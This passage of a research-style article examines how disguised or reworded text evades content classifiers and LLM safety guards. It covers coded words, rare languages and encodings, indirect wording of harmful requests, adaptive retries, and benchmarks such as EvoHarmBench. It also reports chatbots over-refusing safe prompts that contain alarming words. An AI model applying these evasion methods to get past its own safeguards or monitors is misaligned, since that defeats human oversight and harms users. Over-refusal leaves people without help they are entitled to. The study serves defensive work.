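A disguised text's value to its sender is U × (1 − D), where U is the share of readers who understand it and D is the probability that the classifier detects it. Moderate disguise works best, as these invented numbers illustrate. If 95% of readers understand a lightly misspelled scam and the classifier catches it 80% of the time, its value is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. A coded word that 60% understand and the classifier catches 20% of the time has a value of 0.48. A heavier code that only 20% understand and the classifier catches 5% of the time has a value of 0.19.

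Researchers disguised 20 sentences of Covid misinformation in seven ways, at five levels of intensity, and asked seven language models whether each contained misinformation. For six of the seven models, respelling never got half of the sentences through, even at the heaviest level. This is probably because the models' training data contains plenty of misspellings, and conventions such as writing 3 for "e" are well known. Coded words worked much better. For six of the models, fewer than three per sentence were enough to get half of the sentences through.

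The other half of the trade-off, how well readers can still understand the disguised text, is less certain because Fillies and colleagues did not test human readers. They asked the same models to restore the original words instead. With a single coded word in the sentence, GPT-4o-mini restored the original in only 40% of cases. That may be a fair estimate for a stranger, but people in a community that already uses the word would understand it easily. Writers can use heavier disguises when they share more background with their readers.

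This also explains why algospeak keeps changing. A coded word becomes more useful as more readers understand it, but moderators also notice it, and once they add it to the training data, it stops working and people need a new one. Users rarely know what a platform's rules are or when they change, so they also abandon or disguise words that were never a problem. Some coded words enter everyday speech, where many people use them without trying to hide anything. A classifier finetuned on old coded words can therefore miss new ones and flag harmless uses of the old ones.

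### Languages and encodings that the guard reads poorly

Disguised text on a forum has to stay readable to people, but a disguised prompt only has to be readable to the chatbot, which allows much heavier disguises. A large chatbot may be able to read a prompt in Morse code, or in a language with few speakers online. The classifier that screens its prompts is usually much smaller, because it has to check everything with little compute, and it may have been trained on hardly any labelled examples in that form. It then gives a low score to a harmful prompt that the chatbot can read. A classifier that checks the reply may still catch the problem, unless the reply is in the same code or language.

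Harmful text in less-used languages often gets past a classifier even when the writer isn't trying to evade it. *CREST* (2025) reports that guards which block harmful queries in widely used languages let the same queries through in less-used ones. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested language models in 12 South Asian languages and found only 12.8% agreement between languages in the safety verdicts on the same prompts. Some models refused harmless prompts in less-used scripts, while others failed to flag unsafe replies.

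The gap isn't always so large. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a testing exercise that relied on human judgements, found that non-English safeguards lagged only slightly behind English ones, though the lag varied with the type of harm. The exercise tested the safeguards of whole models, not separate guards.

Training on many languages makes a classifier much harder to evade by translation. When Chiuseni and colleagues replaced key phrases in the phishing messages with English or Swahili translations, one of the word-count models lost 70% of its F1, while the two multilingual encoders lost 3% and 5%. The encoders had learned in pretraining to represent a phrase and its translation similarly, so when they learned to associate a phrase with harm in one language, the association largely carried over to its translation.

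### Undoing the disguise before scoring

The direct defence is normalisation, which converts a text to a standard form before the classifier scores it. A program corrects misspellings, repairs spacing, replaces look-alike characters with the usual ones, and decodes any encoding it recognises. The classifier does not need retraining.

Correcting or normalising the text first works well against the disguises it was built for. In tests by Gröndahl and colleagues, spelling errors cut one classifier's F1 from 0.76 to 0.27, and an ordinary spell checker raised it back to 0.68. Another classifier's F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.23, and the spell checker raised it only to 0.43. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, added a normalisation step to a small Polish safety classifier. It recovered 6.9 of the roughly 9 points of F1 lost to disguises, and cut the share of texts whose classification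 changed under disguise from 8.7% to 3.0%.

Normalisation also damages some harmless text. Hosseini and colleagues warned in 2017 that spell checking could cause more false alarms. A spell checker may turn an unusual surname into an insult, or change a dialect word such as the Scots "bairn" (child) to "barn". A rule that replaces 3 with "e" will garble prices and product names. Replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin look-alikes is reasonable when a single Cyrillic letter appears in an English word, but it turns the Russian word "сор" (litter) into the English "cop".

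Developers can limit this damage by normalising less. Górski and colleagues left web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged. They also chose not to restore missing Polish accents, although people often leave them out. Restoring them requires guesswork, because "sad" could be the Polish word for "orchard" or an unaccented "sąd", meaning "court". An operator can also score both the original and the normalised text and act on the higher score. This guards against corrections that hide harm, but not against corrections that cause false alarms.

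Chai and colleagues propose a looser kind of normalisation that doesn't need a rule for each disguise. A language model paraphrases the text several times, the classifier scores the original and each paraphrase, and the system averages the scores. If a disguised scam scores 0.30 and three paraphrases score 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, the average is 0.75, enough for the forum to flag it. The method depends on the language model interpreting the disguised text correctly, and it needs extra computation for every post.

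None of these repairs helps much with a coded word that the language model can't decode. A spell checker will leave "cupcake" alone because it is spelled correctly, and a restatement will probably still be about cakes. Normalisation can't remove harmless padding unless it also picks out the parts of a post that matter. It also doesn't help when the spammer describes the scam in other ordinary words, because the text contains no disguise to undo.

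## Why do classifiers mistake blunt wording for harmful meaning?

Rewording helps harmful texts evade classifiers because training rarely forces a classifier to separate what a text means from how it sounds. In most training sets, harmful texts contain harsh or alarming words and harmless texts mostly don't, so a classifier can get nearly all the examples right by learning to recognize those words, which researchers call shortcut learning.

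The shortcut causes classifiers to miss harmful text and flag harmless text. On the forum, a classifier that has learned the scams' usual words may pass the reworded parcel scam and flag the member's warning that quotes the original.

### How the shortcut gets into the training data

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, measured how strongly each word in a guard's training data goes with each label. They used local mutual information:

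LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log[p(y | w) / p(y)]

Here p(w, y) is how often the word w and the label y occur together, p(y | w) is the probability of the label given the word, and p(y) is the probability of the label overall. If a word carries no information about the label, the logarithm is zero. A word scores highly if it is common and occurs mostly with one label.

In WildGuard's training data, the strongest markers of a safe prompt were the question mark and the words "I", "what", "how" and "can". Harmful prompts were more often commands starting with a word such as "write" or "create". WildGuard could therefore learn to treat questions as harmless, in addition to treating harsh words as harmful.

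Tasawong and colleagues tested whether guards had learned such rules by giving WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, lists of unconnected words that contained no request. Both guards flagged more of the lists as the number of harm-associated words grew. Random words didn't have this effect.

Classifiers keep treating blunt wording as a sign of harm because their training data contains no examples where this gives the wrong answer. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes the same problem in models finetuned to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text that the model will process. When the training data lacks harmless examples that look like attacks, these models learn to reject anything that resembles one.

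Guards that check replies can learn a different shortcut, which is to treat refusal phrases as a sign that a reply is harmless. Developers often collect training replies from safety-trained chatbots, so refusals are common among the harmless examples. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested nine guards from six families and found that adding a refusal phrase to a harmful reply could change the verdict to harmless.

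Activation probes have the same problem. These small classifiers read the activations of the language model they protect, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text. *The Illusion of Intent* tested simple probes before and after removing giveaway words from the prompts. Their AUROC, the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, fell from a perfect 1.0 to below 0.10. Guessing would give 0.5, so the probes were now ranking most harmful prompts below harmless ones.

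Developers can't simply remove a classifier's reliance on particular words, because those words often predict the correct label. Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, and subtracted part of the shuffled prompt's score from the original's. When they fully removed the estimated effect of harm-associated words, WildGuard's average precision over six tests rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, but its recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. Removing the effect of safe-associated words raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 65.1%.

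### Tests that keep the words and change the meaning

Researchers can expose the shortcut with pairs of texts that share most of their words but need different labels. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short cases for 29 tests of hate-speech classifiers. Eighteen tests contain different expressions of hate, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble them. The researchers chose the tests partly by interviewing 21 people at organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees worried that moderation systems flag people who quote abuse to condemn it.

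Perspective, which scored best overall, correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful cases but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It marked as harmless only 3.8% of negated sentences, such as a statement that no member of a group deserves to die, and 15.6% of sentences that quoted hate to condemn it. It caught at least 95% of openly hateful descriptions but only 85% of implied insults, while two finetuned BERT models caught 71% and 61% of the implied insults.

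The classifiers did much better on swearing. Both BERT models correctly classified at least 99% of harmless sentences that contained profanity, and they identified most of the hateful ones. Their training data included many offensive tweets labeled "not hateful", which probably taught them that swearing alone doesn't make a sentence hateful. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) later extended the tests to ten languages.

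*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests chatbots with 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. It pairs a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, with one about how to kill a person. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. The researchers blamed "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words.

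The effect can be strong even in newer chatbots. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) paired each of 150 harmful prompts with a harmless one that kept the sensitive vocabulary. A model with standard safety training refused 98.7% of the harmful prompts and 94.7% of the harmless ones. With training designed to break the link between sensitive words and refusal, the refusal rate for harmless prompts fell to 32.7%, while the rate for harmful prompts only fell to 98.0%.

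Recent guards do well on XSTest. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Sripad Karne set four guards to flag 1% of ordinary chatbot prompts, and at that setting they flagged between 0% and 4% of XSTest's safe prompts. But XSTest consists entirely of short English questions, so a guard that treats questions as safe has an advantage on the safe prompts. WildGuard does more than count words, since Tasawong and colleagues found that it caught 91.5% of the harmful prompts, which are also questions.

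The much harder *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write harmful prompts and rewrite each one into five harmless prompts that chatbots might still refuse. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones that several leading chatbots had refused. Across 32 chatbots, those that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse the hard harmless ones more often (a rank correlation of 0.89).

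*Exstill* (2026), a paper on a computer chip for language models, reports that two Qwen3Guard models flagged 73% and 82% of the hard OR-Bench prompts and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 90.5%. The developers' own two guards flagged 7% and 15%, and the larger one came within about one point of the better Qwen guard's F1 on harmful text. If independent tests confirm these figures, a guard can catch harm without flagging most of OR-Bench. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) found that Llama Guard flagged only 22 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, but a guard may also flag few prompts because it misses a lot of harm.

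Some of OR-Bench's labels may also be wrong. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote may be harmful. That would be about 1,400 of the 80,000, more prompts than the hard set contains. Selecting prompts that several chatbots refused probably concentrates these mistakes in the hard set, so some of the flags there may be correct.

### One request at three levels of explicitness

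HateCheck and XSTest mostly keep the words and change the meaning. In his September 2026 preprint, Karne instead kept the aim of each request and changed its explicitness, or how plainly it states that aim. For example, a spammer could bluntly ask a chatbot for a message that swindles people out of a delivery fee. He could also ask directly for a message that charges delivery on a phone that doesn't exist, or ask indirectly how a notice about a prize and a small charge might read.

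Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Each request needed an indirect, a direct and a blunt version, and a language model wrote whichever were missing. Two models checked that the aim stayed the same and that each version was plainer than the one before. Karne then sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, a chatbot model from Google, and counted a version as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 requests in their indirect version, 71 in their direct version and 12 in their blunt version.

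He also ran the requests through four guards that read the text and three classifiers that read Gemma's activations. He set each threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chatbot users. Gemma refused 344 of the requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer form. The last column below shows how many of these each guard let through in a form that Gemma answered.

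| Guard | Indirect: flagged | Direct: flagged | Blunt: flagged | Passed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 153 |

Every guard flagged more requests as the wording became blunter, while Gemma answered fewer. The guards therefore flagged the mildly worded requests least often, and those were the ones Gemma answered most often. The figures for gpt-oss-safeguard are the least certain because nearly all its high scores are so close to 1 that tiny numerical differences determine some verdicts. Karne used a majority vote over three runs.

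Ordinary recall hides this problem because it counts every catch equally. If Gemma would refuse a request anyway, blocking it first prevents no harmful answer. On the indirect requests, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of those that Gemma refused and 4% of those that it answered. Roughly 80 of its 95 or so catches were requests that Gemma would have refused anyway. Karne argues that testers should report recall on the requests that the protected model would answer. An operator may still want the other catches, for instance to find abusive accounts, but they are weak evidence of how much harmful help the guard prevents.

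Karne sorted the indirect requests into eight categories of harm to check whether the answered ones were about less serious harms, which Gemma refuses and the guards flag less often. With the four guards pooled, recall was higher on refused requests than on answered ones in every category.

Loosening the thresholds reduced the gap but didn't remove it. Even when the guards were allowed to flag 10% of harmless prompts, they let through on average more than a third of the 344 requests. Results were similar for a second chatbot, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 indirect requests and 27 blunt ones. The best guard let through 195 of the 470 requests that Qwen3-32B answered only when they were worded indirectly.

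### Is an indirect request just a milder one?

Karne judges each answer against the original request, not the softened one, to test whether softening a request changes what it asks for. If it does, it could be correct for Gemma to answer the softened request and for the guards to pass it. For 297 of the 344 requests (86%), two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful. Two people who saw only the original requests and a sample of about 200 answers said that nearly all the answers delivered what the original had asked for.

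This is good evidence that the answers would help someone with a harmful aim, but it doesn't show that the indirect wording reveals that aim. A guard has only the text to go on, so a low score may be reasonable if many innocent people would send the same words. Two annotators judged that the three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of 100 cases, but they saw the versions side by side, so they knew from the blunt one what to look for in the indirect one.

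### Why stacking classifiers helped little

A second classifier may catch harmful text that the first misses, but it also adds its own false alarms. Two classifiers that each flag 1% of harmless prompts may together flag nearly 2%. To keep the total at 1%, the operator has to raise both thresholds, and each classifier then misses more harmful text.

With both guards at their original thresholds, the best pair cut passed requests from 153 to 108, but its false positive rate was 1.8%. At the same rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone passed 116. When Karne held each pair to a total false positive rate of 1% and flagged a request if either classifier did, no pair beat the best single guard. All seven classifiers together passed 184. Averaging two classifiers' rankings worked better for one of the 21 pairs, which passed 133.

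The classifiers also tended to miss the same requests. For 15 of the 21 pairs, more requests got past both classifiers than would be expected if their mistakes were independent. Classifiers that read Gemma's activations didn't help, since each let through between 259 and 270 of the 344 requests.

One of the classifiers, Latent Guard, compares a request's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne used the same comparison to give each request a "harm reading", measured in standard deviations of the readings for ordinary harmless prompts. Indirect requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1, above the 2.1 threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, while those it answered averaged 1.2. Softer wording lowered the reading inside Gemma, so a classifier that depends on it misses many of the requests that Gemma answers.

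### Changing the bluntness without changing the text

The flag rates show that blunt wording and high scores go together. To test whether bluntness itself moves the score, Karne changed Qwen3Guard's activations directly and left the text alone. On half the requests, he measured how the activations shift on average between the indirect version and the blunt one. He then added part of that shift to the activations for indirect requests from the other half:

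h′ = h + α × s × e

Here h is the original activation, e is the direction of the average shift, s is the shift's typical length, and α sets the strength of the push. At α = 1, the activations move as far as they typically do when someone rewrites the request bluntly.

Without a push, Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. With the push, the rate rose to 57% at α = 0.2, 91% at α = 0.5 and 100% at α = 1. A push of the same size in a random direction left the rate at 26–28%.

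The direction might have carried information about harm as well as bluntness, since it came only from harmful requests. Karne therefore measured the shift again on 450 harmless prompts that a model had rewritten at the same three levels. Adding this shift raised the flag rate to 70% at α = 0.5 and 96% at α = 1. Because the new direction came entirely from harmless text, the result is strong evidence that Qwen3Guard treats bluntness as a sign of harm. However, Karne tested only one guard and one way of finding directions, and he calls the result consistent with his explanation but not proof of it.

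### Putting each style under both labels

If a guard has learned to treat bluntness as a sign of harm, training it on data that contradicts this shortcut should make it rely on the shortcut less. Karne finetuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and kept the other 197 for testing. After each training run, he reset the threshold so that the guard again flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. The table gives averages over three runs. "Answered" is recall on the 105 test requests that Gemma answered when they were worded indirectly, and "outside tests" is mean recall on 24 sets of harmful prompts from other sources. The two middle columns are false positive rates.

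| Training data | Answered | Harmless, indirect wording | XSTest | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 0.24 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.44 |
| Harmful requests as first written | 0.42 | 0.2% | 13.7% | 0.46 |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 0.98 | 16.1% | 11.2% | 0.64 |
| Harmful and harmless prompts at all three levels | 0.89 | 1.1% | 9.4% | 0.55 |
| The same, plus OR-Bench hard negatives | 0.91 | 2.1% | 8.3% | 0.44 |

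Training on reworded harmful requests alone nearly solved the original problem, but the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm because every indirect rewording in the training data was harmful. It then flagged 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording. Adding harmless prompts at the same three levels of explicitness removed most of these false positives, because explicitness no longer predicted the label. Recall on the answered requests fell only to 0.89.

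False alarms on XSTest remained a problem. The harmless training prompts contained few alarming words, so the guard could still treat those words as signs of harm. Karne tried the usual remedy of adding hard negatives, using 1,350 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. The false-alarm rate on XSTest fell by only about one point, and the gain on outside tests disappeared.

Most OR-Bench prompts are indirect requests close to a harmful subject, and all of them are labelled "safe". Many harmful prompts that use persuasion or an elaborate pretext have the same style. Training on OR-Bench therefore taught the guard to treat that style as harmless, and its recall on the outside tests of persuasion fell from 0.36 to 0.04. When Karne added the same hard negatives to the harmful requests as first written, without including harmful rewordings in that style, recall on the answered requests dropped to 0.04,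 compared with 0.24 for the original guard.

Hard negatives are still useful if their style also appears among the harmful examples. In another run, Karne took 450 harmless requests that contain alarming words and had a model rewrite them at all three levels. He added these to the harmful and harmless rewordings, and changed the loss for every harmless text:

L = −ln(p) + KL(new ‖ old)

The first term is the usual loss, where p is the probability of the correct label. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the finetuned guard's verdict probabilities have moved from the original guard's. Finetuning with this loss halved the XSTest rate to 4.8% and kept recall on the answered requests at 0.88, but recall on persuasion fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

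The ordinary harmless prompts were also necessary. When the only harmless examples were requests with alarming words, the guard gave some everyday prompts scores close to 1. Karne had to raise the threshold above 0.999 to keep false positives at 1%, and recall on the answered requests fell to 0.40.

Similar training raised Llama Guard 3's recall on the answered requests from 0.05 to 0.91, but the model then flagged 30% of XSTest's safe prompts. The extra harmless requests and the added loss term reduced that share to 13%.

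These results come from one author's preprint, and the finetuning experiments measure success against one chatbot, Gemma. The same model wrote the rewordings for both training and testing, so part of the rise from 0.24 to 0.89 may come from the guard recognising that model's style. The smaller gain on outside tests, from 0.44 to 0.55, is a better guide to how the guard handles new wording, but 21 of those 24 test sets are variations on a single benchmark. All the requests were single English messages, and nobody revised a wording after seeing that a guard had flagged it.

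## How do classifiers fare against someone who keeps rewriting?

A spammer whose post the forum blocks can reword it and try again. Most evasion tests leave this out. The testers prepare a fixed set of evasive texts, run each one through the classifier once and count how many it flags. A classifier that does well on a fixed set can do badly against an adaptive attacker, who sees whether a text was blocked and revises it accordingly.

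In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. They chose an attack to suit each defence, gave it plenty of computing power, and reached success rates above 90% against most of them. Four of the defences were detectors for prompt injection, and at least three were finetuned encoders. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the detectors and 71% against the other.

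The search program in these detector tests received the detector's confidence score after every try, an advantage over a spammer, who usually learns only whether the post appeared. More than 500 people in an online competition had less information than the program, but on a selected subset of the tasks they collectively succeeded every time, while the program succeeded 69% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues think fixed tests are misleading because public collections of attacks are small and new attacks rarely resemble them. Many of the texts that evaded the detectors looked harmless out of context, so a detector could have caught them only by flagging many more harmless texts.

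More recent tests also find that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that stopped most attacks in 420 fixed cases let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks, although the adaptive test used only 40 cases from a subset already known to be vulnerable. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), campaigns of 50,000 fixed obfuscation attempts had a confirmed success rate of at most 0.2%, while adaptive search did far better. That study measured the models' own answers, not a separate classifier's verdicts.

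### How much do retries help?

If each rewrite passes with probability p, and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of N tries passes is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of rewritten scams, so the probability p that a rewrite gets through is 0.05. Someone who tries 12 times then has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95^12) of getting at least one through, and someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance. Even if the classifier catches 99% of rewrites, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance.

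Real tries aren't independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates success when some texts are harder to disguise than others. Suppose half of the forum's scams have a 10% chance of passing on each try and the other half never pass. The average is still 5%, but only 36% of the scams get through within twelve tries, because extra tries don't help the ones that never pass.

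Published figures show this effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark in which strong prompt injections succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The newer Opus 5 is much harder to attack, but retries still help the attacker. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that success rose from 0.2% with one attempt to 2.0% within 15, where the formula predicts 3.0%.

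Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single value of p with a Beta distribution, which describes how the chance of success varies from one text to another. When N is large, the share of texts that get through at least once is approximately:

1 − C × N^(−α)

C and α are constants that depend on the distribution. A small α means many of the texts are very hard to get through. In the simple formula, each extra try cuts the share of texts still blocked by the same proportion. In this one, each tenfold increase in tries cuts it by the same proportion, because the texts that remain are the hard ones. In the Opus 4.5 figures, the share still blocked fell from 66.4% at ten attempts to 37% at 100, which gives an α of about 0.25.

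Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per harmful request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries. Their average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a simpler method. They also found that comparing attacks on a single try can give the wrong ranking. Against one chatbot, an attack that did worse than another on the first try had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

Retries also help an attacker less when they are similar. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so a spammer gains little by reposting a blocked scam unchanged. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, put Llama Guard 3 in front of a small Llama chatbot and tried each of 100 harmful requests 100 times. With the same wording each time, 5 of the requests got a harmful answer at least once, compared with 52 when every try was a different paraphrase. Without the guard, the figures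 were 52 and 69, so the guard helped much less against paraphrases.

The simple formula underestimates the chance of evasion when the attacker learns from each failure. Suppose a spammer's first rewrite has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance rises by two percentage points with each later rewrite, reaching 27% on the twelfth. The probability that at least one of the twelve passes is 88%, nearly twice the 46% that the formula gives. Feng and colleagues' method doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the chance of success for a given text stays the same from one try to the next.

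### When does a rewrite count as a success?

A rewrite should count as a successful evasion only if the classifier passes it and people still recognise the harm in it. If a spammer replaces a demand for a fake delivery charge with a remark about the weather, the text can get past the filter but will no longer trick anyone into paying. A test that checks only whether the classifier passes the text would wrongly count this as a success.

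Counting only passes can greatly overstate how often evasion succeeds. In one experiment in *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 was told to rewrite harmful posts so that Gemini 3.1 Pro would pass them. For 79.5% of the posts, GPT-5.5 refused, wrote something that complied with the policy, or returned a warning. Only 12.3% of the posts passed with their harmful meaning intact. If Gemini passed all the harmless output, as it should, a tester who counted only passes would have reported a success rate of about 92%.

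Tests on chatbots have a similar problem, because an answer can count as harmful without being very useful. Zhang and colleagues graded the answers that got past a different defence, in which the chatbot checks each request before answering. On the small Llama model, 67 of 100 requests got an answer that their judge counted as harmful, but only 24 got specific, usable help.

Checking the meaning of thousands of rewrites by hand is slow, so researchers usually use a language model as the judge. The judge can make mistakes, and a program that searches for high scores may find texts that fool the judge instead of texts that work. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

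### EvoHarmBench

EvoHarmBench, from researchers at Alibaba, applies both conditions to content moderation. It starts with 5,002 real posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms, all of which escaped moderation until users reported them. The posts cover five categories: pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and "traffic diversion", which means luring users to an outside contact.

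Five professional moderators recorded what each post meant and how its writer had disguised it. The researchers grouped similar posts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts. The simulated attacker looks for a rewriting strategy that works for a whole cluster, much as a spammer would reuse a trick that had worked before.

In each round, a language model rewrites the posts, and the moderator under test passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a short reason. The attacker's model scores how well each rewrite preserves the original's harmful meaning, from 0 to 1, and uses the verdicts, reasons and scores to propose a new strategy. A strategy's score is the average of these meaning scores over the cluster, with blocked rewrites counted as 0. The new strategy replaces the old one only if its score is higher.

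After twelve rounds, Jian and colleagues counted a rewrite as a success if it passed the moderator and had a meaning score of at least 0.5. The table compares these results with the share of the original posts that each moderator missed when it checked them once.

| Moderator | Original posts missed | Success after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
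| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The miss rates in the middle column are high partly because every post had already got past a real platform's moderation. The moderators were also told to pass a post when the evidence was thin, to avoid blocking ordinary users. Both tests used the same instructions, so this leniency probably raised both sets of miss rates, but it can't by itself explain the rise of 42 percentage points.

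The 80.3% is the share of posts that pass in a single version, using the best strategy for their cluster, not the chance that at least one of twelve tries passes. Success rose quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off, so a spammer wouldn't need many rounds to benefit. However, the attacker chose each strategy using the same posts on which the final score was measured, so the strategies may work less well on new posts.

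Against the seven large models, evasion succeeded less often for abuse (62.5% on average) than for pornography (91.7%) or gambling and fraud (89.8%). Jian and colleagues suggest that categories with more flexible or coded language leave more room for evasion. An insult may also lose its force when the writer makes it indirect, whereas a gambling advertisement still works if readers can find the site. Smaller models didn't show the same pattern, and 95.3% of the abusive posts got past them.

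### Finetuning on ordinary moderation data

Jian and colleagues tested the three smaller models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, before and after finetuning on 5,000 posts from a real moderation platform. The posts covered the same five categories as the benchmark, and half were harmful. The average success rate across all six versions was 91.2%.

Finetuning lowered the attacker's success rate against Qwen3-4B from 92.2% to 89.1%. The rate went from 91.2% to 91.4% against Qwen3-8B and from 90.6% to 92.5% against DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Most of the improvement in Qwen3-4B came from pornography, where the attacker's success rate fell from 98.6% to 79.0%, while it rose slightly for traffic diversion and spam.

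The finetuned models may still have become better at catching ordinary harmful posts, since this comparison covers only posts that an attacker had revised. But finetuning gave them little protection once the attacker could use their outputs to revise posts. Five thousand posts is also a small training set by current standards, and the result doesn't show whether training on the attacker's own rewrites would help.

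### Do the rewrites work on other moderators?

Switching models would probably stop only some of the rewrites that an attacker developed against the previous one. Jian and colleagues took 1,000 final rewrites developed against each of GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini and tested them unchanged on the other two. Between 48.7% and 55.4% succeeded, compared with 72–77% on the original model.

A spammer could therefore practise on one model and have a reasonable chance against another, though these three models already missed 32–37% of the original posts. The transferred rewrites raised the miss rate by roughly 14 to 21 percentage points, about half or less of the gain on the model the attacker had practised on. The rest of the gain seems specific to that model.

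The results depend even more on the attacker's model. In the main test, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did the rewriting, judging and strategy revision, and its success rate against Gemini was 73.0%. With Qwen3-32B in all three roles, the rate was 39.9%, barely above the 37.1% of posts that Gemini missed without any rewriting. Part of the difference may come from Qwen3-32B being a stricter judge.

### How far can the 80.3% be trusted?

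To check the judge model, human annotators reviewed 438 rewrites that had passed moderation. They thought the harm still came through in 228 (84%) of the 272 rewrites that the judge had counted as successes, and in 128 (77%) of the 166 that it had rejected.

The 80.3% success rate isn't necessarily the conservative lower bound that Jian and colleagues conclude it is, because some of the counted successes were wrong as well. If the same proportions held for all the rewrites against the seven large models, the counted successes that people confirmed would alone give a rate of 67%. If every other rewrite had also passed moderation, the total would reach about 83%. The true rate could therefore be somewhat lower or higher than 80.3%, but would still be far above the 38.4% for the original posts.

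Like Karne's annotators, the judging model could compare each rewrite with the original, which ordinary readers can't do. A rewrite needed only a middling score to count as a success, and in the traffic diversion category it could get that score even if a reader had to think hard to recover the contact details. Some of the successes might therefore be of little use to a spammer.

The simulated attacker had more help than a spammer would, because it received the moderator's written reasons for each decision. Most platforms don't tell a poster which part of a text caused the block. The study doesn't test how much of the attacker's success depends on those reasons.

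EvoHarmBench also contains no harmless posts, so it can't measure false positives. A moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score, an evasion success rate of 0%. The seven leading models were general-purpose models following a written instruction, and nobody set them to a common false positive rate, so some may simply have been stricter than others. The posts are all in Chinese, which has many characters that sound alike, and the rates may differ in other languages.

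### A test in which rewriting backfired

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for a system that protects chatbots. The system first compares a prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. If the prompt isn't similar enough to any of them, a language model checks it against summaries of attack strategies from 30 research papers. The system also checks the chatbot's reply. In the main tests, it wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts.

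For the adaptive test, Chang and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1,440 jailbreak prompts by replacing words with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds each. The model stopped rewriting a prompt once it was no longer similar enough to the known ones.

| Prompts that | Original wording | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| passed the similarity check | not given | 16.1% |
| passed both checks on the prompt | 6.9% | 3.3% |
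| got a harmful answer | 4.9% | 1.4% |

Rewriting made the prompts less successful, probably because the attacker tried only to reduce similarity to known prompts and received no reward for passing the strategy check or getting a harmful answer. Chang and colleagues suggest that the changes removed some of the wording that made the jailbreaks work. In EvoHarmBench, by contrast, only rewrites that passed the moderator's final verdict and kept their meaning improved a strategy's score.

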